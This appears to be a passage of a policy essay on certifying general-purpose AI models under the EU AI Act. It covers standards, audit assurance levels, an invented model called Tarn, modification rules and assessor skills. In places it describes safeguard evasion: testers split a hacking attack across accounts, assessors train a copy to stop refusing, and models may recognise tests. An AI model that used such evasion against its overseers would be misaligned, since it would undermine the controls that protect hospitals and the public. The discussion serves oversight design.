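The reverse also happens. A provider that has no copyright policy breaches Article 53, but its model is no more dangerous as a result.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask for risk mitigation when an evaluation of a model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, even without a breach. A future certificate scheme would need to leave that power intact because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. That is reasonable for pressure cookers, whose makers have long known how they fail. But a new model's worst hazards may come to light only after release, so it would be a mistake to assume the model is safe because it is presumed to conform.

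### Standards for models and the "state of the art"

The Act allows harmonised standards for models, but those the European Commission describes as under development are for high-risk systems. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The work has been slow, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures the two standardisation bodies took to have key standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

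One standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management for high-risk AI, is now in place. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published its reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence*, describes it as intended primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market. A model company could use its methods, but a quality management standard doesn't determine how dangerous a model is allowed to be. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, is no substitute even for high-risk systems, because the Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the Act's quality management requirements.

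Harmonised standards for models may be years away. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was delaying them to try out the Code of Practice first, and that companies could lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

It also matters who would write the standards for models. Experts from industry, civil society and academia draft the current AI standards in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, with Commission officials as observers. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more openness about this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The case for openness would be even stronger for models, because fixing a capability threshold in a standard would mean deciding how much help with a weapon is too much, which is a political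 question as well as a technical one.

Evaluations under Article 55 must use state-of-the-art methods. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Act doesn't describe these methods in technical detail and that legislators expected the writers of standards to do so. Without a standard, "state of the art" could mean whatever the leading developers ordinarily do. The companies under assessment would then together set their own requirements, and nobody could fault one for skipping a test that its rivals also skip. The term could also mean the best published method, but then a company might fail for not using a method published the month before, when nobody yet knew whether it worked.

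For high-risk systems, the European Commission's request to the standardisation bodies refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which suggests methods that experts accept. This would be a sensible reading for models too. But GovAI reports that providers still test for biological risk in ways that are hard to compare, so there may be few generally accepted methods to rely on. An assessor would then have to defend the choice of methods in every report.

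### Reviewing a company against its own safety framework

Many leading developers have already written requirements for themselves in safety frameworks, which are company policies for keeping catastrophic risks from their models, such as large-scale cyberattacks, to an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published such a framework by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues propose voluntary, independent reviews of whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

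The reviewer first has to turn the company's promises into claims that can be checked. The simplest method is to grade each promise as the company wrote it. This takes little work and is easy for outsiders to follow, but it leaves much to interpretation.

A more demanding method is to translate each promise into controls, meaning specific measures a reviewer can look for. If the aim is to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include two named staff members who monitor it, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each new release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of these controls. A reviewer can also grade the maturity of a company's processes on a five-level scale. For a promise to forecast dangerous capabilities, a company at the lowest level does little or no forecasting, while one at the third level, which is often the target, forecasts consistently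 and uses the results in its decisions.

None of these methods helps when a promise commits the company to nothing. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, wording the company could hardly breach. OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework "speculative". Some companies also define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors release, so one company's lapse can loosen another's limits.

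One objection is that the company would be certified against rules it wrote itself, so it could pass by promising little. Promising more would make it more likely to fail, so a scheme that rewarded passing might push companies to weaken their frameworks.

Homewood and colleagues partly answer the objection by separating compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. Only adequacy reviews examine whether a framework and the way a company applies it are good enough for the risks. A compliance review is still useful because outsiders, and even many employees, often can't tell whether a company keeps its promises.

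It is also normal in product safety for companies to write their own rules. Under module H, the manufacturer designs its own quality system, but the notified body decides whether that system meets the legal requirements. A compliance review lacks this outside judgement. Brundage and colleagues would supply some of it by having auditors compare a company's practices with applicable regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. Much of that best practice comes from the same few companies, however, which weakens it as a check.

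The objection therefore rules out presenting a compliance review as a safety certificate, but it doesn't rule out the review itself. An honest notified body would say on the certificate who wrote the rules: "The provider followed version 3 of its own safety framework. We did not assess whether the framework is adequate."

### Levels of assurance

A reader of the certificate would also need to know how thorough the assessment was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The table simplifies their examples and includes their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

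| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access and some internal information | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
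| 2: moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, safety cases and staff | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years, with white-box access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
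| 4: very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and inspections at short notice | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in a finding, whether the finding is good or bad. An auditor might conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If the level isn't stated, "certified" could mean either three weeks of testing through an API or years of monitoring inside the company.

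Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud, so anyone relying on them is largely trusting the company to be honest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be feasible in 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon.

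Their proposal goes further than product law, which covers goods for sale. They want auditors to assess the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm without being released. At the higher levels, an auditor would also have to examine research models the company never plans to put on the market.

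## How an assessment would run, step by step

Annex VII of the AI Act sets out one detailed procedure for assessment by a notified body. The body audits the provider's quality management system and then examines the technical documentation of a particular AI system. It can also ask for data, further tests and, as a last resort, the trained model. The full procedure applies to biometric systems. Since July 2026, the audit and the follow-up checks have also been part of the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

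No law extends Annex VII to general-purpose models, so this example is invented. A company called Tarn develops a model with systemic risk, Tarn 4.1. It sells the model through an API and as a coding agent, and releases a new version every three weeks. A future law requires Tarn to obtain a certificate and sets two requirements. The first is a quality management system like the one Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. The second has no equivalent in the Act. Skilled testers spend 300 hours trying to make the model, with its safeguards on, attack a simulated hospital network, and they must fail.

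### Auditing the company

In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the provider first submits an application that lists the AI systems its quality management system covers, with technical documentation for each. The application also describes the quality management system and the procedures that keep it effective. AESIA counts 13 elements that the description must cover. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and must give its reasons.

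Articles 53 and 55 don't require model providers to have a quality management system, so Tarn might have no such file. If it had signed the voluntary Code of Practice, it would at least have a safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might contain, including sections on monitoring after release, independent external assessors, model reports and responsibility for risk. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the Code. An auditor could start from such a framework, but it concerns catastrophic risks, and a quality management system also has to cover routine matters such as data management and record keeping.

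The auditors would probably pick a few recent releases and ask for the records of each. Suppose Tarn's rules require a security test before every release, but the auditors see in the records that testing of one version began two days after customers received it. That is a nonconformity even if the version passed. The body could withhold approval until Tarn proved that it now tests every version before release.

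### The technical file

Annex VII requires a separate application for each system, with the technical documentation listed in Annex IV. For a model, the nearest equivalent to Annex IV is Annex XI, which lists what providers must document under Article 53. Tarn already has to keep this documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, but a notified body has no right to see it.

Every provider's file must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must also describe how the provider designed and trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. Because Tarn's model has systemic risk, its file must also give in detail the evaluations and their criteria, metrics and results. Where applicable, it must describe adversarial testing, the system architecture and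 adaptations such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples).

An auditor could find a nonconformity here under existing law. If Tarn's file contained only the statement that the model "performed well" in cyberattack tests, with no criteria or method, the file would not meet Annex XI, and the AI Office could already take up the matter. But even a complete file would lack much of what a notified body receives for a high-risk system.

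| Annex IV, for a high-risk system | Annex XI, for a model | Related duty for a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| The version and its relation to earlier versions | The release date | Keep the documentation up to date |
| Test logs, and reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed | Evaluation results and methods | None on logs or signatures |
| Changes planned in advance, and how the system will stay compliant | Nothing | None |
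| The risk management system | Nothing | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Cybersecurity measures | Nothing | Protect the model and its infrastructure |
| The plan for monitoring after release | Nothing | Track and report serious incidents; wider monitoring is voluntary, under the Code |

Article 55 requires Tarn to do several things that Annex XI doesn't require it to document. A notified body would need either a longer list of required documentation or the power to request further information, as the Commission has. Annex XI also doesn't mention filters or account monitoring, although Tarn relies on them to meet the hospital requirement. A thorough description of the system architecture might include them.

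The missing version history would make it hard for the body to write the certificate, which must contain the data needed to identify what it covers. Tarn could supply a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one number in the file would change the hash. Tarn would also need to supply the filter settings, the list of connected tools and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). Customers who use the model through an API never hold the weights and couldn't check the hash, so the body would have to check it on the servers that answer their requests.

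### From the documents to the model itself

If the documents leave doubts, the body can get full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and only as far as its task requires, through a remote connection if appropriate. It could search Tarn's training data, which would be too large for anyone to read in full. Suppose it looked for the 200 questions in one of Tarn's cybersecurity tests and found 40 of them in the training data, with answers. The model might have memorised part of the test, so its score would be poor evidence. At present the Commission could demand this kind of information from Tarn, but a private assessor couldn't.

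The body may also require the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must itself run adequate tests, "as appropriate". A body that finds the provider's tests convincing can therefore certify a system without running it. That rule would be a poor fit for the hospital requirement if only Tarn's own staff had tested the model. Suppose the body repeats the test with specialists in hospital networks. In the 210th hour, one of them splits the attack into harmless-looking requests across a dozen accounts, and the agent completes it. The model fails, although Tarn's testers honestly reported 300 hours without success. The closest equivalent to this repeat test in current law is an evaluation by the AI Office.

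As a last step, the notified body may request access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters. It must give reasons for the request, need the access to assess conformity, and have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. The Commission already has its own power to demand the weights of general-purpose models.

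Leaving the model until last would waste time in Tarn's case, though it is reasonable for a face recognition system, whose error rate an assessor can measure from outside. To learn what Tarn's model can do without its safeguards, the body might want to train a copy to stop refusing requests, either with the weights or through a service on Tarn's machines. If the copy then solved hacking tasks that Tarn had described in its file as beyond the model, the file would be wrong, and the filters would have to stop a more capable attacker than Tarn had assumed. A law for models should let the body ask at the start to train such a copy.

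### Issuing and losing the certificate

If the system conforms, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" with its conclusions and any conditions for validity. Otherwise it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. It must also report refusals to its notifying authority and the other notified bodies, so Tarn couldn't apply to another body without that body knowing about the refusal.

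If a system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. Retraining may be a nuisance for a small biometric system, but it could mean repeating months of work for a large general-purpose model. A law for such models would probably have to allow a lesser remedy, such as further training, if tests showed that it worked.

Under Article 44, a certificate lasts for the period it states, up to five years for AI in regulated products and four for the uses listed in Annex III. The notified body can extend it for further periods after a reassessment. At Tarn's pace, a four-year certificate would span almost 70 versions of the model, so the rules on changes to the model would matter far more than the expiry date.

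If a system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. After the successful attack on the simulated hospital, for example, the body might give Tarn ten days to link related accounts in its monitoring. If Tarn missed the deadline, the body might restrict the certificate to the API without the coding agent.

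A certificate can also be at risk if the body that issued it loses its designation. Properly issued certificates then stay valid for nine months, provided that a national authority confirms the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that another notified body takes immediate responsibility for them and finishes its own assessment within 12 months. The authority can extend the nine months in three-month steps, by up to 12 months in total. If only one or two bodies were able to assess models like Tarn's, there might be no other body to take over.

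While the certificate is valid, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may run additional tests. The provider must give it access to the places where staff design, develop and test the systems. Annex VII doesn't specify the audit frequency or mention unannounced visits. For medical devices, according to AESIA, notified bodies carry out annual audits and unannounced on-site audits, and they recertify products every five years.

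Tarn would go through about 17 new versions between annual audits. The notified body could check more often by opening an ordinary customer account under another name and repeating part of the hospital test. This would be the easiest way to find out whether customers receive an agent with weaker filters than the one in the file.

### Which changes should reopen the certificate

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan for. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or purpose, and the body decides whether a supplement to the existing certificate is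 enough or a new assessment is needed.

For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes to other systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, points out that this lets providers choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. Tarn could write that it "will improve the model regularly" and then claim that every later version was planned. To prevent this, the body should accept only plans that state which parts may change, which tests each version must pass and which results would stop a release.

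The choice of baseline version also matters. Suppose the plan lets the model's score on a hacking test rise by up to three points. If Tarn compares each version with the one before, the score could rise by 51 points in 17 releases without breaking the rule, whereas comparing each version with the one the body examined would limit the total rise to three points. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have together become substantial, although it wants routine updates to stay outside the regime and warns that the check would add to the compliance burden.

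CERRE also observes that general-purpose systems generally lack an assessed baseline, so the Act's test doesn't transfer to them directly. Tarn's first certificate would provide one, but it would still be difficult to decide which tests to repeat after a modification. Under the Commission's guidance on product rules, a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, can change the casing without affecting the dosing software. In a model, the same weights produce computer code, medical advice and refusals, so it is hard to know in advance what further training will leave unaffected.

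If Tarn rewrites the system prompt to make the agent more concise, a short automatic retest should be enough. The weights are the same, and the notified body has already tested the model against hostile prompts because API customers write their own system prompts. If Tarn deletes an instruction not to scan other people's networks, it should report the change, and the body should repeat the relevant part of the hospital test. CERRE lists revised prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can alter a system's risk.

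**Further training.** Tarn spends two weeks training the model on difficult programming tasks, and it becomes much better at finding bugs, which is also a large part of breaking into a network. Every change to the weights should trigger the full set of automatic tests. If the results stay within the limits in the plan, a supplement to the certificate is enough. If they don't, the notified body should reopen the certificate, even if Tarn calls the version a minor update.

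Tarn connects the agent to a program that scans networks and runs commands on remote machines. The weights haven't changed, so the hash on the certificate still matches, but the agent can now carry out attacks that it could previously only describe. This change should reopen the certificate. Customers can connect tools too, and CERRE notes that providers with many API customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor what those customers build. The certificate should therefore name the tools the body tested and state that it doesn't cover others.

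Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Tarn's model on its own hospital records and sells the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a high-impact model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that few modifications are likely to reach this level for now. A firm that does reach it has duties only for the modification, such as adding the new data sources and methods to the original documentation (CMS, *General-purpose AI models*).

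Computing power is a poor test for a safety certificate, because a firm can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with very little of it. The firm's work shouldn't reopen Tarn's certificate, or any customer could invalidate it, but the certificate shouldn't cover the altered copy either. If the firm used Tarn's own fine-tuning service, Tarn could run the automatic tests on the copy before handing it over, and the notified body could issue a supplement. If Tarn had published the weights, it would have no chance to test the copy first.

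Updates to an AI system also affect products that depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarms. An update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients may not count as a substantial modification, but it changes the scores that the second system receives. The alarms may then become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second system. If an insulin pump ran on Tarn's model and Tarn released a new version every three weeks, the pump maker might repeatedly have to ask whether the pump needed a new assessment. It would want Tarn to keep one version available, unchanged, for years.

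### Assessment before internal use

A provider must have a high-risk AI system assessed before placing it on the market or putting it into service, including for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. Its preamble suggests that a company that uses its own model purely internally has no duties as a model provider if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. As CERRE notes, this exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. Their providers must therefore consider risks from internal use, but they don't need anyone's approval before that use begins.

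There are good reasons to assess a model before it goes on sale. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, so a certificate at the point of sale would have come too late. It is also unclear where testing ends and release begins. CERRE describes companies putting unreleased models on public comparison sites, sending some users' requests to a new version and giving selected customers private previews. If all of this counted as testing, thousands of people could use a model before anyone had assessed it.

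But a company also learns what its model can do by using it internally, and a body can't run a 300-hour test on a model that is still in training. Splitting the assessment would be more practical. When approving the quality management system, the body would check how Tarn contains and monitors new models internally. It would examine the model itself before anyone outside the company used it, even in a preview. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already treats evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle".

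Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criterion for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. Under a certificate scheme, the provider could send the same notice to the notified body, which could then check the containment measures before staff began using the model as an agent.

### Type examination or full quality assurance

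Under type examination (module B), Tarn would get a certificate for version 4.1 and would need additional approval for almost any change to the weights. Even if each review took only a month, Tarn would have a newer version ready before the notified body had approved the last one. Tarn could save up its changes and release two large updates a year, but then customers would wait months for improvements, including better safeguards.

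Full quality assurance, module H, suits this pace better, because Tarn could issue new versions under its approved quality system without seeking approval for each one. The notified body should also examine the design, as in module H1, for each new generation of the model and for any change that takes the model outside the agreed limits.

The best objection to module H is that it depends on knowing which processes lead to safe products, and nobody knows a procedure that reliably produces a safe model. The company that profits from the model would also decide whether to release most versions of it.

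The objection is strong enough that process approval shouldn't stand alone. The body could keep a set of tests that Tarn never sees and run them automatically on every version before release. A version that exceeded the limits couldn't be released under the certificate. This would be a small type examination, quick enough to repeat every three weeks. It wouldn't catch a hazard that nobody knows how to test for yet. Full examination of every version might not catch it either, but the slower pace would leave more time to find the problem in one version before the next reached customers.

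## Competence: what assessors would need to know and have

In the Tarn example, the safeguards failed only because a specialist in hospital networks thought of splitting the attack across a dozen accounts. A team without that specialist might have finished its 300 hours and passed the model. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be competent, but its rules are written for high-risk AI systems and leave most of the detail to national authorities. No law specifies what a certifier of general-purpose models would have to know.

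### Competence in the AI Act

In the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 31* page, paragraph 10 requires a notified body to carry out its tasks with "the requisite competence in the specific field". Paragraph 11 requires it to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI systems, of data and data computing, and of the requirements for high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 requires the body to have adequate resources, processes and quality management, and suitable cybersecurity.

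The article doesn't mention degrees, years of experience or a minimum number of staff. Each notifying authority decides what is enough, so one country might accept a body that another turns down. In its 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission planned guidelines on the competences of assessment bodies and the procedure for designating them.

A notified body can subcontract work if the provider agrees, according to *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The body must ensure that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the notifying authority, and take full responsibility for the work. The article's last paragraph, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the body to keep its assessment of the subcontractor's qualifications and the records of the work available to the authority for five years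 after the subcontract ends.

A notified body could pay professional hackers to attack Tarn's simulated hospital, but it couldn't simply pass on their conclusion, because Article 31 requires it to have enough competence in-house to evaluate outsiders' work. If the hackers reported 300 hours without success, someone at the body would have to be able to tell whether they had tried only published tricks, or had given up whenever the agent refused a first request.

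Article 33 would cause other problems for models. Tarn could refuse consent to the best team and accept a weaker one, so a law for models should limit refusals to stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. The subcontractor must also satisfy Article 31, which requires documented procedures and liability insurance. Three university virologists who know which answers would help a weapon maker are unlikely to have either, so the body might have to employ them directly.

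### The skills a model assessment would take

Article 31's phrase "relevant types of AI systems" would have to be much more specific for models. The table lists the skills a certifier of Tarn's model would need. One of them, interpretability, is the study of the computations inside a model.

| Skill | What the assessor would use it for |
|---|---|
| Evaluation design | Deciding whether attacks on a simulated hospital say much about attacks on a real one |
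| Elicitation | Giving the model better tools, prompts and training until its score stops rising |
| Biology and cybersecurity | Recognising which answers would really help an attacker |
| Interpretability | Looking for internal signs that the model has recognised a test |
| Statistics | Working out how many tasks and repeats a result needs |
| Secure computing | Holding weights and attack methods without leaking them |
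| Audit practice | Sampling records, interviewing staff and noticing what is missing |
| Law | Linking each finding to a requirement, with reasons that survive an appeal |

Elicitation is probably the easiest of these to do badly without realising it. Suppose the agent fails a hacking task because its scanning tool returns results in a format the agent can't read. An inexperienced assessor records that the model can't do the task. A better one reads the transcript, repairs the tool, allows twenty attempts instead of one, and finds that the model succeeds in six. Both assessors followed a test procedure and could document it perfectly.

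General technical skill can't easily replace domain knowledge. A programmer can test a model's code by running it, but can't tell whether the model's instructions for growing a virus leave out the step where beginners usually fail. Nobody should test those instructions by following them.

The statistics needn't be advanced, but they affect the verdict. If a model must score below 20% on a biology test and gets 17 of 100 questions right, its true rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 25%, so the test hasn't shown that the model is under the limit. If it gets 170 of 1,000 right, the range narrows to roughly 15% to 19%. An assessor who doesn't know this could certify the model based on the shorter test.

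To test a copy of a model on its own premises, a certifier would need expensive specialised chips and security good enough to protect the weights from theft by criminals and foreign intelligence services. If five notified bodies held copies of the weights, a thief would only have to break into the least secure one, which is a good reason to test on the provider's machines where possible. The certifier would also need test questions that no model has seen, and people to keep writing new ones.

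### What accreditation would and wouldn't test

Accreditation is the usual evidence of competence, and it relies on a family of international standards for assessors. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body (2026), sets out which standard applies to which activity. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services, ISO/IEC 17025 for testing and calibration laboratories, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that audit and certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies. Under Article 32 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a body that meets the criteria in the relevant harmonised standards also meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies, as far as those standards cover them.

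Neither the EU nor the member states have set a standard for bodies that carry out the Annex VII procedure. The association of Europe's accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, because Annex VII includes an examination of the technical documentation as well as an audit. For module H it recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1 in several cases, but adds that the auditors must know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it. Jacobs and colleagues explain that accreditation for management systems alone doesn't give a body the competence to assess technical systems. They consider the requirements adequate for high-risk AI when auditors must also have this product knowledge.

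Module H is also the best procedure for a model with a new version every three weeks, so the same gap in competence would arise there. A body accredited only for management systems could confirm that Tarn's safety committee met before each release, but it might not be able to judge the quality of the test results the committee was given.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It requires auditors to know about AI, but they still audit only the management system. Since ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't match the Act's quality management requirements, skill in certifying against it would at best partly qualify an assessor.

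ISO/IEC 17025 looks more promising because it covers testing itself. It works well when a laboratory has a settled method and something reliable to compare its results with. A laboratory testing a cooker's safety valve can check its pressure gauge against a better one, but a laboratory testing an AI model's hacking ability has no reference model whose true ability is known. It could therefore use an approved method, get a score of 12% every time, and still be wrong because the method never brings out what the model can do.

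CEN/CLC/TR 17894, a technical report on AI conformity assessment that the European standardisation bodies published in December 2024, reviews existing methods and looks for gaps in them, but doesn't set a test that an assessor can pass or fail. It favours ISO/IEC 17065 for third-party assessment of high-risk systems. Its clause on testing general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, takes up less than one of its 50 pages.

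An accreditation body could fill the gap by writing a scheme for models that adds practical tests of elicitation to ISO/IEC 17065. It would then need people who can tell good elicitation from bad, and would have to recruit them from the same small group as the certifiers do.

### Who has the skills now

The large testing companies, such as the TÜV companies, BSI and DEKRA, are strongest in audit practice and product law. They know how to examine a technical file, refuse a certificate and defend the refusal. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026), from the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, includes BSI and DEKRA's Dutch and German companies. An item on a news aggregator, BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, describes DEKRA as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems under the AI Act. This is thin evidence, and accreditation is not the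 same as notification. Even if the report is right, it shows competence only in systems such as face recognition, where an assessor can count errors against known identities.

Specialist evaluators have most of the other skills. METR tests what AI agents can do on long tasks, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Staff at both routinely work on evaluation design and elicitation. Neither organisation is a certifier, so neither has a duty to monitor clients for years or suspend certificates. Their contracts with AI companies could also disqualify them under Article 31's independence rules.

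Public institutes are a third source of expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute has produced some of the evidence on models' hacking abilities that the Commission now cites. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported in July that the EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. An even split across the eight skills in the table would put four or five people on each, with no one assigned to management or correspondence with providers.

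The natural arrangement would be for a testing company to run the assessment and subcontract the model tests to a specialist evaluator, which Article 33 already allows. But Article 31 requires the testing company to be able to judge the subcontractor's work, so it would still have to hire several people capable of doing the tests themselves.

### Designations under the AI Act so far

Article 35 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the bodies notified under the Act and keep it up to date. After the political agreement on the Omnibus, Team-NB wrote that designation procedures could start only once the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, which might happen in early 2027 if they acted quickly. On that forecast, no bodies would have been designated under the Act by the end of 2026.

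Many countries were slow to decide which authority would designate notified bodies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation, counted nine member states that had named both their market surveillance and notifying authorities by 17 June 2026. Six had named neither, so a testing company in any of those six had nowhere to apply. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur says that the authorities that already notify bodies under product laws will do the same for AI, unless the legislature decides otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur would therefore judge the AI competence of bodies that test radio equipment.

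The shortcut in Article 43(3), for bodies already notified under product laws, is meant to bridge the delay. A body can use it only if it has already been checked against four paragraphs of Article 31, two on independence and two on competence. That check doesn't cover paragraph 2, which contains the cybersecurity requirement. A body could therefore use the shortcut to examine a manufacturer's training data before anyone had checked the body's computer security under the AI Act.

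It also isn't clear how an old notification could prove competence in AI. An authority that approved a lift inspector in 2016 would have asked about cables and brakes. Because Article 43(3) requires evidence from the existing notification, a strict authority could decide that the inspector doesn't qualify, while a lenient one could treat competence in lifts as competence in lifts that contain AI.

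It is also unclear what happens after 28 January 2028, the deadline for these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act. The preamble to the Omnibus describes the power to assess AI under the shortcut as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying, with no end date for the power. If the power ends after 18 months, it expires before the rules for AI in products begin and helps only manufacturers that seek assessment early. If a body may continue while its application is pending, the shortcut will still be available when those rules begin. The second interpretation fits the article better and makes more practical sense.

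The Omnibus also reduces the paperwork. If the product law provides for it, a body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both designations. It can reuse documents from earlier designations. A body designated under several of these product laws applies only once under the AI Act, and the result counts for all of them.

While the Omnibus was under negotiation, BSI (2026) argued that designation under product law shouldn't override the AI Act's own requirements for notified bodies. BSI could have gained from an easier route, which makes its argument more credible, although strict requirements also suit a large company that can afford to meet them. The easier route doesn't help a body that wants to certify general-purpose models, because no designation exists for certifying them.

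### Does experience with machines and medical devices carry over?

The notified bodies for medical devices think much of their existing expertise applies to assessing AI, at least for AI in medical devices. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB points out that its members have assessed AI in devices for years under the existing software rules. It expects the new difficulties to be mainly administrative and legal.

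That is a fair claim about a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, because the program has one purpose and an assessor can compare its answers with those of radiologists. Some of the same habits would be useful with Tarn: reading a risk analysis sceptically, asking which patients the test data left out, and following a product after its release.

But years of work on medical software don't teach two skills that assessors of general-purpose models need. The first is thinking like an attacker, because Tarn's safeguards fail when somebody spends weeks looking for a way through them, whereas the tumour program mostly fails by accident. The second is finding out what a model can do, which is a large part of assessing a general-purpose model. The tumour program can't do much that its maker hasn't looked for.

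Team-NB itself sees data as a difficulty, because notified bodies need both secure, lawful access to manufacturers' data sets and good independent data for their own tests. To test a program that reads X-rays, a body could ask for images from a hospital that had no part in developing it. Independent questions are harder to find for a model trained on a large share of everything people have published, so the body would have to write its own and keep them secret.

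Machinery inspectors and other product testers may have more to learn. Jacobs and colleagues note that several of the older procedures, including type examination, don't require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. A body that has only examined specimens may have no experience auditing how a company works. It will now need that skill for high-risk AI in products too.

Of the eight skills in the table, audit practice and product law carry over well from work on products such as pressure vessels, while statistics and secure data handling carry over in part. A testing company would have to hire or subcontract for the other four.

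### Capacity and the pace of releases

Experience with medical devices also suggests that there may be too few notified bodies. In October 2025, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, told the Commission that a shortage could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). Its members had been through a similar round of designations when the EU replaced its medical device laws. After the Omnibus agreement, Team-NB calculated that less than two years would remain to designate the bodies and assess the devices, and predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline. Notified bodies have an interest in faster and simpler designation, but Team-NB was also predicting delays in its own members' work, which is unlikely to help them attract clients.

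The number of notified bodies can also make capacity look larger than it is. DEKRA, DNV and Eurofins each appear more than once on Team-NB's membership list, as different companies with separate identification numbers. If companies in one group share the same few AI specialists, two notified bodies may have the capacity of one.

General-purpose models would arrive for assessment much faster. If a company released four models every seven weeks, and each needed a certificate that took six months, about 15 newer models would be waiting by the time the first certificate arrived.

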